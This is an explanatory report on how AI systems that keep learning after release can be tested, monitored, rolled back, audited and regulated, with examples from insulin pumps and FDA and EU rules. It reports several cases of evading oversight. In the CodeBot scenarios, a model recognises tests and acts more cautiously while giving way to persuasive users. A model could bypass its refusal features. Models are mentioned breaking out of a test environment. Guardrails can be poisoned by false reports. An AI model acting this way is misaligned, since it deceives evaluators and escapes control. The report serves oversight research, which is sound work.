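The gate can also test a new policy before any user is exposed to it, by reweighting records collected under the old one. Suppose a website shows advertisement A to half its visitors, and a new policy would show it to 80%. Each recorded visit with A counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each visit with the alternative 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. For a series of choices these factors multiply, so ten choices in a row with a factor of 1.6 give one record a weight of about 110. A few such records can dominate the estimate, so the test needs far more data.

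The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If it tested two candidates on the same data, the chance of approving a bad one could rise from 5% to 10%. To avoid fitting quirks in a small data set, it can also blend the candidate with the old policy. In an equal blend, an action that the old policy chose 40% of the time can be chosen between 20% and 70% of the time.

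Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the chance that a series of updates includes a bad one, which was too low. The corrected limit is k × δ for k updates, where δ is the limit for a single update. If δ is 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. At Cursor's pace, that would take about four days. To keep the total risk over 100 updates to 5%, the company would have to set δ at 0.05%. Proving the gain of 0.03 would then take about 4,200 trials per update instead of 1,700.

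Even so, this kind of gate is a good defence against slow decline, because it requires evidence that each version is good enough, not just a lack of evidence of harm. Thomas and colleagues kept the original policy's performance as the minimum throughout their experiments. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar gate to a driving program but compares each candidate with the current policy, so the standard rises with every update it accepts.

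A gate protects only what its score measures, and its guarantee assumes that future users resemble past ones. If the score measures only helpfulness, the program's refusals can weaken even though every update passes the gate. In a UMass Amherst announcement, Thomas describes a later framework that lets users add separate conditions. His example is an insulin pump whose program may try to improve its dosing but must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

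### Insulin pumps that adapt to the patient

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can make a person pass out within hours. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that calculates the dose.

Insulet's Omnipod 5 predicts glucose an hour ahead and adjusts insulin delivery every five minutes. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, it recalculates its adaptive basal rate, an estimate of the background insulin the patient needs, whenever the patient changes the disposable pump, about every three days. It averages past doses, giving the most weight to those delivered by the last four or five pumps.

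The user sets the glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL, and the program can't change it. The program also can't deliver insulin at more than four times the adaptive rate, which it learns. If the adaptive rate rises from 1 unit an hour to 1.2, this cap rises from 4 to 4.8, so it prevents a sudden overdose but not a gradual rise in the dose. The device therefore also limits how high the adaptive rate can go, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*. If the sensor signal is missing for more than 20 minutes, the pump can switch to the adaptive rate or a rate programmed by hand, whichever is lower. Users can also turn the automated mode off.

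The iLet, from Beta Bionics, adapts more and leaves the user fewer decisions. It starts with only the patient's body weight and makes all dosing decisions itself, according to the trial summary on Stanford Health Care's website. Users announce their meals but don't count carbohydrates.

The iLet's main trial lasted 13 weeks and randomly assigned two people to the device for every one who continued with their usual care. A Dutch conference report, *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, gives the total as 440 participants, including another group of adults who used the iLet with a faster insulin. The main measure was HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over about three months. At the end of the trial, it was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet than with usual care. Among adults on the standard insulins, HbA1c fell by at least half a percentage point in 43%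 of those using the iLet, compared with 17% of those in usual care. The comparison was fairly demanding because 31% of participants had already been using a partly automated system.

The evidence is weaker on the most dangerous error, a dose that causes severe low blood sugar. Physician's Weekly (2022) reports 17.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. Over 13 weeks, that is roughly 10 episodes among the 219 people using the iLet and 3 among the 107 receiving usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* pools four studies and finds little increase in low blood sugar. Those studies also lasted only 13 weeks, so they can't show whether the doses drift over several years. A US government institute was the trial's main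 funder, according to NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management* (2022), and Beta Bionics paid part of the cost.

*Closed-loop therapy* reports a randomised trial of Omnipod 5 in which adults using it spent 61% of the time in the target range, compared with 44% in the control group. Records from 47,740 adult users over a year show a median of 66% of the time in range and 0.9% below it. These records have no control group, but they cover far more people and a longer period than the trials.

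The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared Omnipod 5 in January 2022, according to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, and the iLet bionic pancreas in May 2023. For this kind of clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Medical Xpress' *Clinical trial shows bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management* (2022) reports that trials of the bionic pancreas provided the safety and efficacy data that regulators needed. By the end of the iLet trial, each participant's device had settled on different doses, so the trial had tested how the program learns across hundreds of patients as well as the program that was first installed. The pump can adjust a patient's doses without new approval, but a significant change to the algorithm itself needs a new review or a change plan that the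 FDA has authorised in advance.

This is possible because the task is narrow and its results are easy to measure. The program chooses one quantity, a sensor reports the effect every few minutes, and doctors agree on what a good reading is. There is a reasonable default dose if the program fails. A chatbot has none of these advantages, since it can produce almost any text and may never receive feedback on whether its advice helped.

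Fixed limits can prevent an insulin pump from meeting the needs of pregnant patients. The American Diabetes Association recommends fasting glucose below 95 mg/dL for pregnant women with diabetes, but Omnipod 5's lowest target is 110 mg/dL. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies* suggests that turning off the automated mode overnight may help some patients. The need for insulin also drops at birth faster than the pump's averaging can follow. Two patients whose pumps went back to their pre-pregnancy settings before delivery did not develop low blood sugar afterwards.

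### Undoing an update

If the small firm's user decides that the ten newsletters were spam after all, the filter can subtract them from its counts. It then returns to exactly the state it would be in if the user had never rescued them.

A company can't subtract the effect of one example so simply from a program that learns by gradient descent. In the publisher's reading-time program, w started at 3, fell to 2.8 after a 2-minute document and then rose to 3.44 after a 6-minute one. Adding back the 0.2 from the first step gives 3.64, but w would be 3.6 if the program had never trained on the first document. The results differ because the first step made the second one larger. In a large network, millions of later steps can depend on the one that a company wants to remove.

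Machine unlearning is the search for ways to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. Developers can remove it exactly by going back to a checkpoint from before the unwanted data and repeating all the later training without it, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove an example, developers then retrain only the model trained on it. But each model learns from less data, which can make the combined answers less accurate.

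Approximate methods train the existing model further so that it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. This takes much less computation, but the material may still be in the weights. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that had gone through several such methods. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights by storing each with only 4 bits. The same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10 unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that one method had suppressed. These results cover particular methods and models, but they show that a model can pass a test of forgetting while still retaining the material.

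Stored text is easier to remove, but its content may remain in other notes. One email agent summarised two severance payments as a range, and it would still have had that range if someone had deleted both emails. Software that records the sources of each note can also find and delete the notes derived from a deleted source.

A reset works best for updates that apply to a single user. A service that keeps a separate adapter for each user can delete a user's adapter and return that user to the shared model. But if the user's conversations were also used to train the shared model, the reset doesn't undo that training.

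### Guardrails that learn from reported failures

A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI agent is about to do and allows or refuses it. The right decision often depends on local circumstances. Colleagues may share information to coordinate routine work, for example, but not a client's insurance details. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns such distinctions from failures that users report, while the language model behind it stays unchanged.

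At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules in plain language. The software counts how many reports support each rule and how many contradict it. From these counts it calculates a value that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, assuming all accuracies were equally likely at the start. The guardrail uses the rule only if this value is at least 0.55.

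For a rule with s supporting reports and no contradictions, the estimate is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule comes into use once five reports support it, because one report gives a value of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, which meets the threshold. If one report contradicts the rule, it needs about seven supporting reports. When similar cases have had different answers, the software also writes narrower rules, which it can use even if they don't meet the threshold. If no stored rule applies, the software relies on the original guardrail alone.

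Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful requests. They measured performance with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect guardrail.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| LiSA without the threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

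The threshold barely changed the average when every report was correct, but it prevented much of the damage from wrong reports. With correct reports, most of LiSA's advantage over using only general rules came from the narrower rules.

LiSA's threshold is a weaker test than the gate of Thomas and colleagues, who keep separate data for testing, because the reports that produced a LiSA rule also count as its first evidence. The simulated errors were also random, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be systematically wrong. Five people filing the same false report could be enough to bring a rule into use, including one that permits something harmful.

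An operator can set a higher threshold for rules that permit actions than for rules that forbid them, although the simulations did not show how well this works. A fixed list of actions that the guardrail always refuses, whatever it has learned, would be more dependable. However, the guardrail could then never learn that one of those actions is legitimate in a particular workplace.

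## How can a system be overseen when it changes after it was tested?

In his January 2026 post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez argues that a test report on a model that keeps learning goes out of date, because users are talking to a later version than the one an outside institute tested.

### A coding assistant six months after its test

Barez's example is CodeBot, an invented coding assistant whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives little help with exploiting known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Barez then imagines three ways six months of use could make these findings wrong.

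In one scenario, CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. In another, users object when CodeBot refuses a request, often explaining, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns to give way after an objection, which makes it easier for an attacker to persuade. In the last scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers tend to ask, and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Repeating the original tests would then give a reassuring result that doesn't apply to everyday use.

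Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models and was probably still far off. He was referring only to changes in weights. But stored notes can also make test results out of date, so the problem already affects assistants with memory.

Engineers can keep testing the system as it changes. Barez points out that a system that learns from all its interactions will also learn from its tests, and may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Engineers can avoid this by testing a copy of the current version with learning switched off, then deleting the copy. They still have to decide how much to test and how often.

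### What a clean test says about the next version

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If reviewers check 200 interactions with each version of CodeBot and find no failures, they can claim only that each version fails less than 1.5% of the time. If every user has a separate copy and 30 interactions with one copy show no failures, the upper limit on that copy's failure rate is 10%.

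Pooling test results from successive versions gives a tighter limit on their average failure rate, but the current version may be worse than average. Suppose reviewers have checked 200 interactions with each of ten versions, 2,000 in all, without a failure. They can then be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below about 0.15%. But if the first nine versions never fail and the tenth fails 1% of the time, the average is only 0.1%, and there is a 13% chance that 200 interactions with the tenth will show no failure.

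To apply the pooled result to the current version, reviewers have to assume that no update raises the failure rate by more than some amount d. If the current rate is p, the previous version's rate was at least p − d, the one before that at least p − 2d, and so on back to p − 9d. The average is then at least p − 4.5d, which gives

p ≤ 0.15% + 4.5d

If d is 0.1 percentage points, the current version fails at most 0.6% of the time, well below 1.5%. If d is 0.3 points, the limit is 1.5% again, so the older tests don't lower it.

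A small value of d is hard to justify. Limiting the KL divergence of each update gives a value for d, because an update can't raise the failure rate by more than √(KL/2) if users' requests stay the same (Pinsker's inequality). But guaranteeing a d of 0.1 percentage points this way would require a divergence of at most 0.000002. In the earlier example, the divergence was about 0.07 when flattery rose from 10% to 23%.

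Pooling results across users requires a random sample of their copies. Suppose reviewers check 30 interactions with each of 100 randomly chosen copies and find no failures. The average failure rate of those copies is below 0.1%. But if the reviewers apply the rule of three to the 100 copies instead of the 3,000 interactions, they can't rule out that up to 3% of all copies have a fault serious enough for 30 interactions to expose it. Volunteers would be a poor substitute, since someone whose assistant encourages a harmful habit may not want a reviewer to see it.

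### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can test every version of a system that learns separately from each user. They propose that evaluators study how such systems change and use the findings to forecast how a particular copy will develop.

Before release, evaluators run many copies of the system through long periods of simulated use, and each copy learns from feedback as it would after release. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, for example to imitate an attacker, or have simulated users react to what each copy does. They can also let the system choose its own next step, as an agent does when it decides which website to open.

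The evaluators pause the learning at regular intervals and give every copy the same tests. These measure what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A company might run 500 copies of CodeBot through six simulated months and test each one monthly. If 15 copies end up refusing too rarely, the estimated risk under that kind of use is 3%, and the company can look for what those 15 histories have in common.

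The evaluators then use the results to train a monitor, a separate program that forecasts the system's behaviour. Each training example combines the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the results of tests run afterwards. Once the product is in use, the monitor might estimate the probability that a user's copy will refuse too rarely a month from now. Its estimates should be calibrated, so that about 10% of the copies given a 10% probability end up refusing too rarely. It should also warn the company when a copy is becoming hard to predict, so that the company can pause the copy's learning or return it to an earlier state.

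Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the simulations to be most useful against slow changes in ordinary use. Against attackers they rely more on the forecasts, since a monitor may detect that a series of messages is pushing the system toward harmful behaviour. As an early example of forecasting, they cite work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. Forecasting months of change in memory or weights is much more ambitious, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments on it.

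A monitor's forecasts can be no better than the simulations it was trained on. In the earlier example of an assistant that settles on either brief or detailed replies, a monitor trained only on cases that end in brief replies would make wrong forecasts for the rest.

For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues also want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. One option is an update rule that shrinks the differences between copies, as retraining did for the bank's forecasts when b was 0.5. Another is to limit how much experience a system builds up, so that its behaviour can still be forecast. If forecasts for an assistant became unreliable after three months, for example, the company could clear its memory before then.

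Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on a model's output will still catch plainly harmful replies, but may miss new kinds of harm that a system has learned since release, or detect them too late. Companies also fine-tune and attack their models before release to find out what they could become, but those tests don't account for how people later use a particular copy. Researchers in traditional continual learning do test a program after every step, which is practical when it learns a short list of well-defined tasks from one source.

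A harder objection to answer is that general-purpose systems may be chaotic or have many possible end states however developers design them. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede this is possible and say only experiments can settle it. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes their proposal a research programme rather than a method companies could rely on today.

### Asking every version the same questions

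A check that takes fewer resources is to ask each version the same questions and measure how much its answers differ from the original model's. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tried this with three models small enough to run on a laptop: Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion.

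The researchers trained one LoRA adapter per model on three tasks in turn, using 500 examples of each. The tasks were judging whether central-bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each task, they tested the model on all three and on a reference set, a fixed collection of questions that they never used for training.

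Drift on the reference set is the KL divergence between the new and original models' probabilities for the first token of the reply. The tokens the new model picks are typically 1.6 times as probable as they were in the original at a drift of 0.5, and 20 times as probable at a drift of 3. The table gives average accuracy on the three tasks, with drift in brackets, averaged over three runs.

| Model | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
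|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 52.2% (3.02) | 43.8% (3.68) | 32.0% (8.02) |
| Qwen | 52.4% (0.47) | 61.0% (0.37) | 59.1% (3.27) |
| Llama | 53.7% (0.49) | 57.8% (0.66) | 48.5% (3.80) |

After the first task, Gemma's drift on the reference set was already about six times that of Llama and Qwen, though its task scores showed no problem. Its accuracy on bank statements had risen by 32.7 percentage points, the largest gain of the three models, and its average was close to the others'. After training on science, Gemma's accuracy on bank statements fell by 23.7 points, while Llama's fell by 2.3 and Qwen's did not fall. In Gemma's case, the high drift was a warning one stage before the task scores fell.

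Drift was an unreliable alarm in these results. After the arithmetic stage, Qwen's drift was higher than Gemma's at the first stage, yet its average accuracy had fallen by only two points. An alarm set at a drift of 3 would have stopped both models. Across 18 checkpoints, including a second series with the tasks in reverse order, higher drift was correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68). In the reversed series alone, the correlation was −0.29, which could easily be chance. Paula and colleagues conclude that the measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds for intervention.

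The study measured accuracy, not safety, so it doesn't show whether drift would give early warning of weaker refusals. A company could test this by including harmful requests in its reference set and checking whether the probability of refusal changes.

### Expiry dates for test results

A test result can also go out of date when a company edits the system prompt or connects a new tool. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that every test result carry a review deadline and a record of the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions and memory. The record also states how strongly the result depends on each part. The table below shows what happens to the result when a part changes.

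| Dependence on the changed part | Small change | Medium change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the test result still holds. A result that needs a retest can support an existing approval only until a deadline, and it can't justify giving the system more authority. When a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, and Srivastava stresses that unresolved does not mean safe. For example, if CodeBot's company replaced the model, the malware test would become invalid, but a test of a spending limit enforced by ordinary code could remain valid.

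The scheme suits occasional changes better than continuous learning. A single note or weight update would normally count as small, so if a result's dependence on the changed part were rated only "relevant", a hundred updates could pass without anyone reviewing the result again. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme doesn't model this accumulation and advises organisations to limit total change. They could limit drift from the approved version, measured on a reference set, if researchers find thresholds that work. Nobody has yet validated the scheme in practice, and the entries in the table are illustrative defaults.

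### Alarms and their errors

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews 87 papers and draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants. It found wide agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but no settled methods. Participants asked how to detect drift, what baseline to compare a system with and how large a deviation should trigger action. The correct answer to a real user's question is often unknown or becomes clear only much later, so even a fall in accuracy can be hard to detect.

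Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%. Less sensitive checks would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real faults.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recommends treating an audit as a continuing estimate of the risk that a system is violating a stated requirement. It points to statistical methods whose guarantees remain valid however often someone checks the data. The requirement also has to be precise, because auditors who define fairness differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The paper's example is COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that COMPAS had different false positive rates for different racial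 groups and discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups.

Adding a second safeguard may help less than it seems to. Suppose an automatic alarm misses 10% of faults and human reviewers miss 20%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of faults get past both. But if they tend to miss the same faults, as they might when faulty code looks professional, as many as 10% can get past both. Srivastava advises assuming this worst case until a test shows otherwise.

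### Tracing a failure and undoing it

Suppose CodeBot writes malware for a user. The cause could be its original training, something it learned after release, or both. Barez warns that this makes responsibility harder to establish, and suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned during use. To replay the failure, engineers need the records they would keep for a frozen model and any notes the software retrieved.

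With these records, investigators can repeat the request on the original weights and the current ones, each with and without the user's notes. If malware appears only when the current weights and the notes are combined, deleting the notes would fix this user's problem, but other users' notes might trigger the same fault.

If the current weights produce malware even without notes, engineers can search for the update responsible. If there have been 128 updates since a version known to refuse, they can find it in seven steps by testing the version halfway through the range and halving the remaining range each time. Each step takes many attempts because replies vary. If a faulty version writes malware 5% of the time, engineers need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which adds up to about 400 attempts over the seven steps.

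This search works only if one update introduced the fault and later ones kept it. A slow decline over 100 updates has no single cause. Even when a single update is at fault, it may combine thousands of users' interactions. Participants in the NIST workshops also said that logs are often spread across many computers, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened.

A staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches. The company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. Srivastava would allow such restricted use while evidence is incomplete, but notes that capping the percentage of users limits only the scale of a failure. If the possible harm is serious, a separate safeguard has to protect even those few users. A short trial also can't reveal faults that take months of use to develop.

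Rollback can be incomplete. If engineers restore last week's weights, the notes that the faulty version wrote this week remain in users' memory stores and can still influence replies. The engineers also have to restore the notes from the same date, or find and check the ones written since. Restoring the older notes deletes anything useful that users told the assistant during the week.

### Cost, privacy and recognising a test

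Thorough oversight takes a lot of testing and review. Testing 500 simulated copies of CodeBot six times each on the 330 harmful instructions used by Qi and colleagues would require 990,000 replies, not counting the simulated use between tests. If new versions came at Cursor's pace, checking 200 interactions per version would mean reviewing almost 1,000 a day, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would raise that to over 14,000. Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, particularly when it needs human reviewers.

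Barez hopes that interpretability will eventually make checks easier. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 internal features responsible for refusals, a program could check after every batch of updates whether those features were still intact. It might also detect damage before the model's replies changed. Barez acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed network and that mature tools for tracking changes don't exist. A model could also keep all 50 features and learn to bypass them.

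Testing one user's version raises a privacy problem, because the auditor needs that user's notes or adapter, and the notes may mention an illness or a failing marriage. According to Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activities can identify them. Combining many users' data protects their privacy better, but it can hide the few versions that have gone wrong.

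A company could run the auditor's tests inside its own systems and share only the scores. The auditor wouldn't see the notes, but would have to trust the company to run the tests properly and couldn't read the replies behind a surprising score.

Rao and colleagues, like Pacchiardi and colleagues, also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Pausing learning during tests stops a system from learning about them, but doesn't help if it can already recognise them. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary requests and compare the results with a random sample of real conversations. If CodeBot fails none of 3,000 tests but 5 of 1,000 real conversations, the tests are missing failures that occur in real use. CodeBot may have recognised the tests, or users may be asking for things that the testers didn't think of. To find out, evaluators have to read real conversations,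 which raises the privacy problem again.

### What outside evaluators can see

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams usually have full access to its models and training data. Trusted outside auditors typically have partial access, such as to documentation and controlled tests, and regulators have partial or full access. Independent researchers and users can only send inputs and read the outputs. An adaptive system is even harder for this last group to examine, because the version a researcher sees depends on that researcher's own history and may behave differently from anyone else's.

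An audit's success can depend on how much access the auditors have. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Workshop participants also complained that outside evaluations are often done only once. Barez argues that auditors of a system that keeps learning would need continuous access to its training data, updates and current weights.

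In September 2026 the leading companies promised outsiders more access, though still much less than that. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops at the company and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. It said only that evaluators might work in its offices on the most sensitive projects, as some had done before.

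OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which had already investigated how its models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had gone further and named the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic. Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. It said that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither exists yet. Accenture's independence is open to question because Anthropic is paying it and because it is the largest customer for Claude Code.

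OpenAI's offer covers models still in training or evaluation. Constantin mentions no arrangement at either company for outsiders to examine the memories or personal versions that develop once people start using a product.

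## What do laws and regulators require of systems that change after approval?

Regulators must approve some products, such as medical devices and aircraft, before companies can sell them, and they examine each product as it is at that time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that the FDA, the US agency that cleared the adaptive insulin pumps, evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use.

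A product that keeps learning changes after approval, so the law has to specify which changes need a new examination. Requiring one for every change would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep their products from changing, while requiring none could let a company get one program approved and end up selling another. The usual compromise is to exempt changes that the company described and the regulator accepted before the product went on sale.

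### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with an application for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

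The agency published its guidance on plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. In August 2025 it issued a new version, which recommends the same three parts for a plan. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that this part include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

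The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The manufacturer fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with the original device and with the version being replaced. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't fix it, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the change out.

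The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the original detects 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points, every later version must detect at least 88%, so small losses can't add up over many updates.

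A manufacturer can seek clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the law requires the manufacturer to use the version the FDA reviewed, without those changes. The manufacturer can use the changed version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### Automatic and local updates

A plan has to state whether people take part in an update or software makes it automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying, but it doesn't specify what the limits should be.

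The plan must also state whether every device will receive the same change or whether changes will differ for particular hospitals or patients. The manufacturer describes the conditions that justify any local changes. In another FDA example, software recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies.

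Local versions are harder to test because each is used on fewer patients. If a reliable test needs 500 cases and a hospital treats 50 patients a year with the condition, the hospital would need ten years to collect enough cases. The manufacturer could combine cases from several hospitals, but the result would be less informative about any one of them.

Users should be able to find out that their device may change. The FDA recommends that the label mention machine learning and the plan. It also recommends that manufacturers update the label to describe the changes they make. The agency expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as changes accumulate, and asks whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

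### What a plan does not cover

The FDA's August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Hypothetical examples in the 2024 text show which changes the FDA thinks need one.

| Device | Change under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
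| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of a collapsed lung |

In the ventilator case, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer could not test it as promised. The FDA can treat a device that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, and can then seize the device or seek a court order.

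Retraining accidentally gave the monitor a new ability. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate did not change, but the manufacturer noticed that it could now predict instability. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application because it wants to advertise this ability. A system that learns in use could also gain an ability that nobody notices, and the tests in its plan would not necessarily reveal it.

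A plan can't change what a device is for, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* concludes that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

### Few plans, and mostly frozen devices

Most manufacturers of AI devices did not use change plans between 2023 and 2025, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*, citing the consulting firm Innolitics, reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included one. Both companies sell services to the industry, but the figure is consistent with the research.

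The share among all AI devices is probably lower, because the FDA authorised many of them before it published its final guidance on plans. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, count more than 1,500 authorised devices by June 2026. The FDA had authorised 692 of these by 2023, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

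Afdideh and colleagues write that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, so the model stays frozen until the manufacturer releases an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The developers retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device, which allowed them to replace one frozen version with another. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears), and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Insulin pumps that adapt to each patient are a partial exception, because only their algorithm is locked.

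A frozen device's performance can still decline, and the FDA may not find out. Boris Babic and colleagues examined 943 adverse event reports involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. As Afdideh and colleagues explain, the reporting system collects individual events, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. If a program detects 90% of strokes one year and 85% the next, no single missed stroke shows the decline.

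### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both frozen and adaptive software, because Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Providers often carry out this check themselves.

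The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. It defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

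This resembles an FDA plan, but the procedure is less developed. Afdideh and colleagues write that it remains unclear what counts as a substantial modification, and that no EU law yet creates an equivalent of the FDA's process. Medical devices must also meet separate EU device rules, under which an update may require another assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. The proposed reform would add change plans to the device rules, but only for changes that manufacturers can anticipate.

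Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a lender whose program refuses a group of applicants and then never learns that they would have repaid. It's less clear how it would apply to the bank whose forecast settled at 2%, since that forecast is accurate even though the bank's interest rates caused half the defaults.

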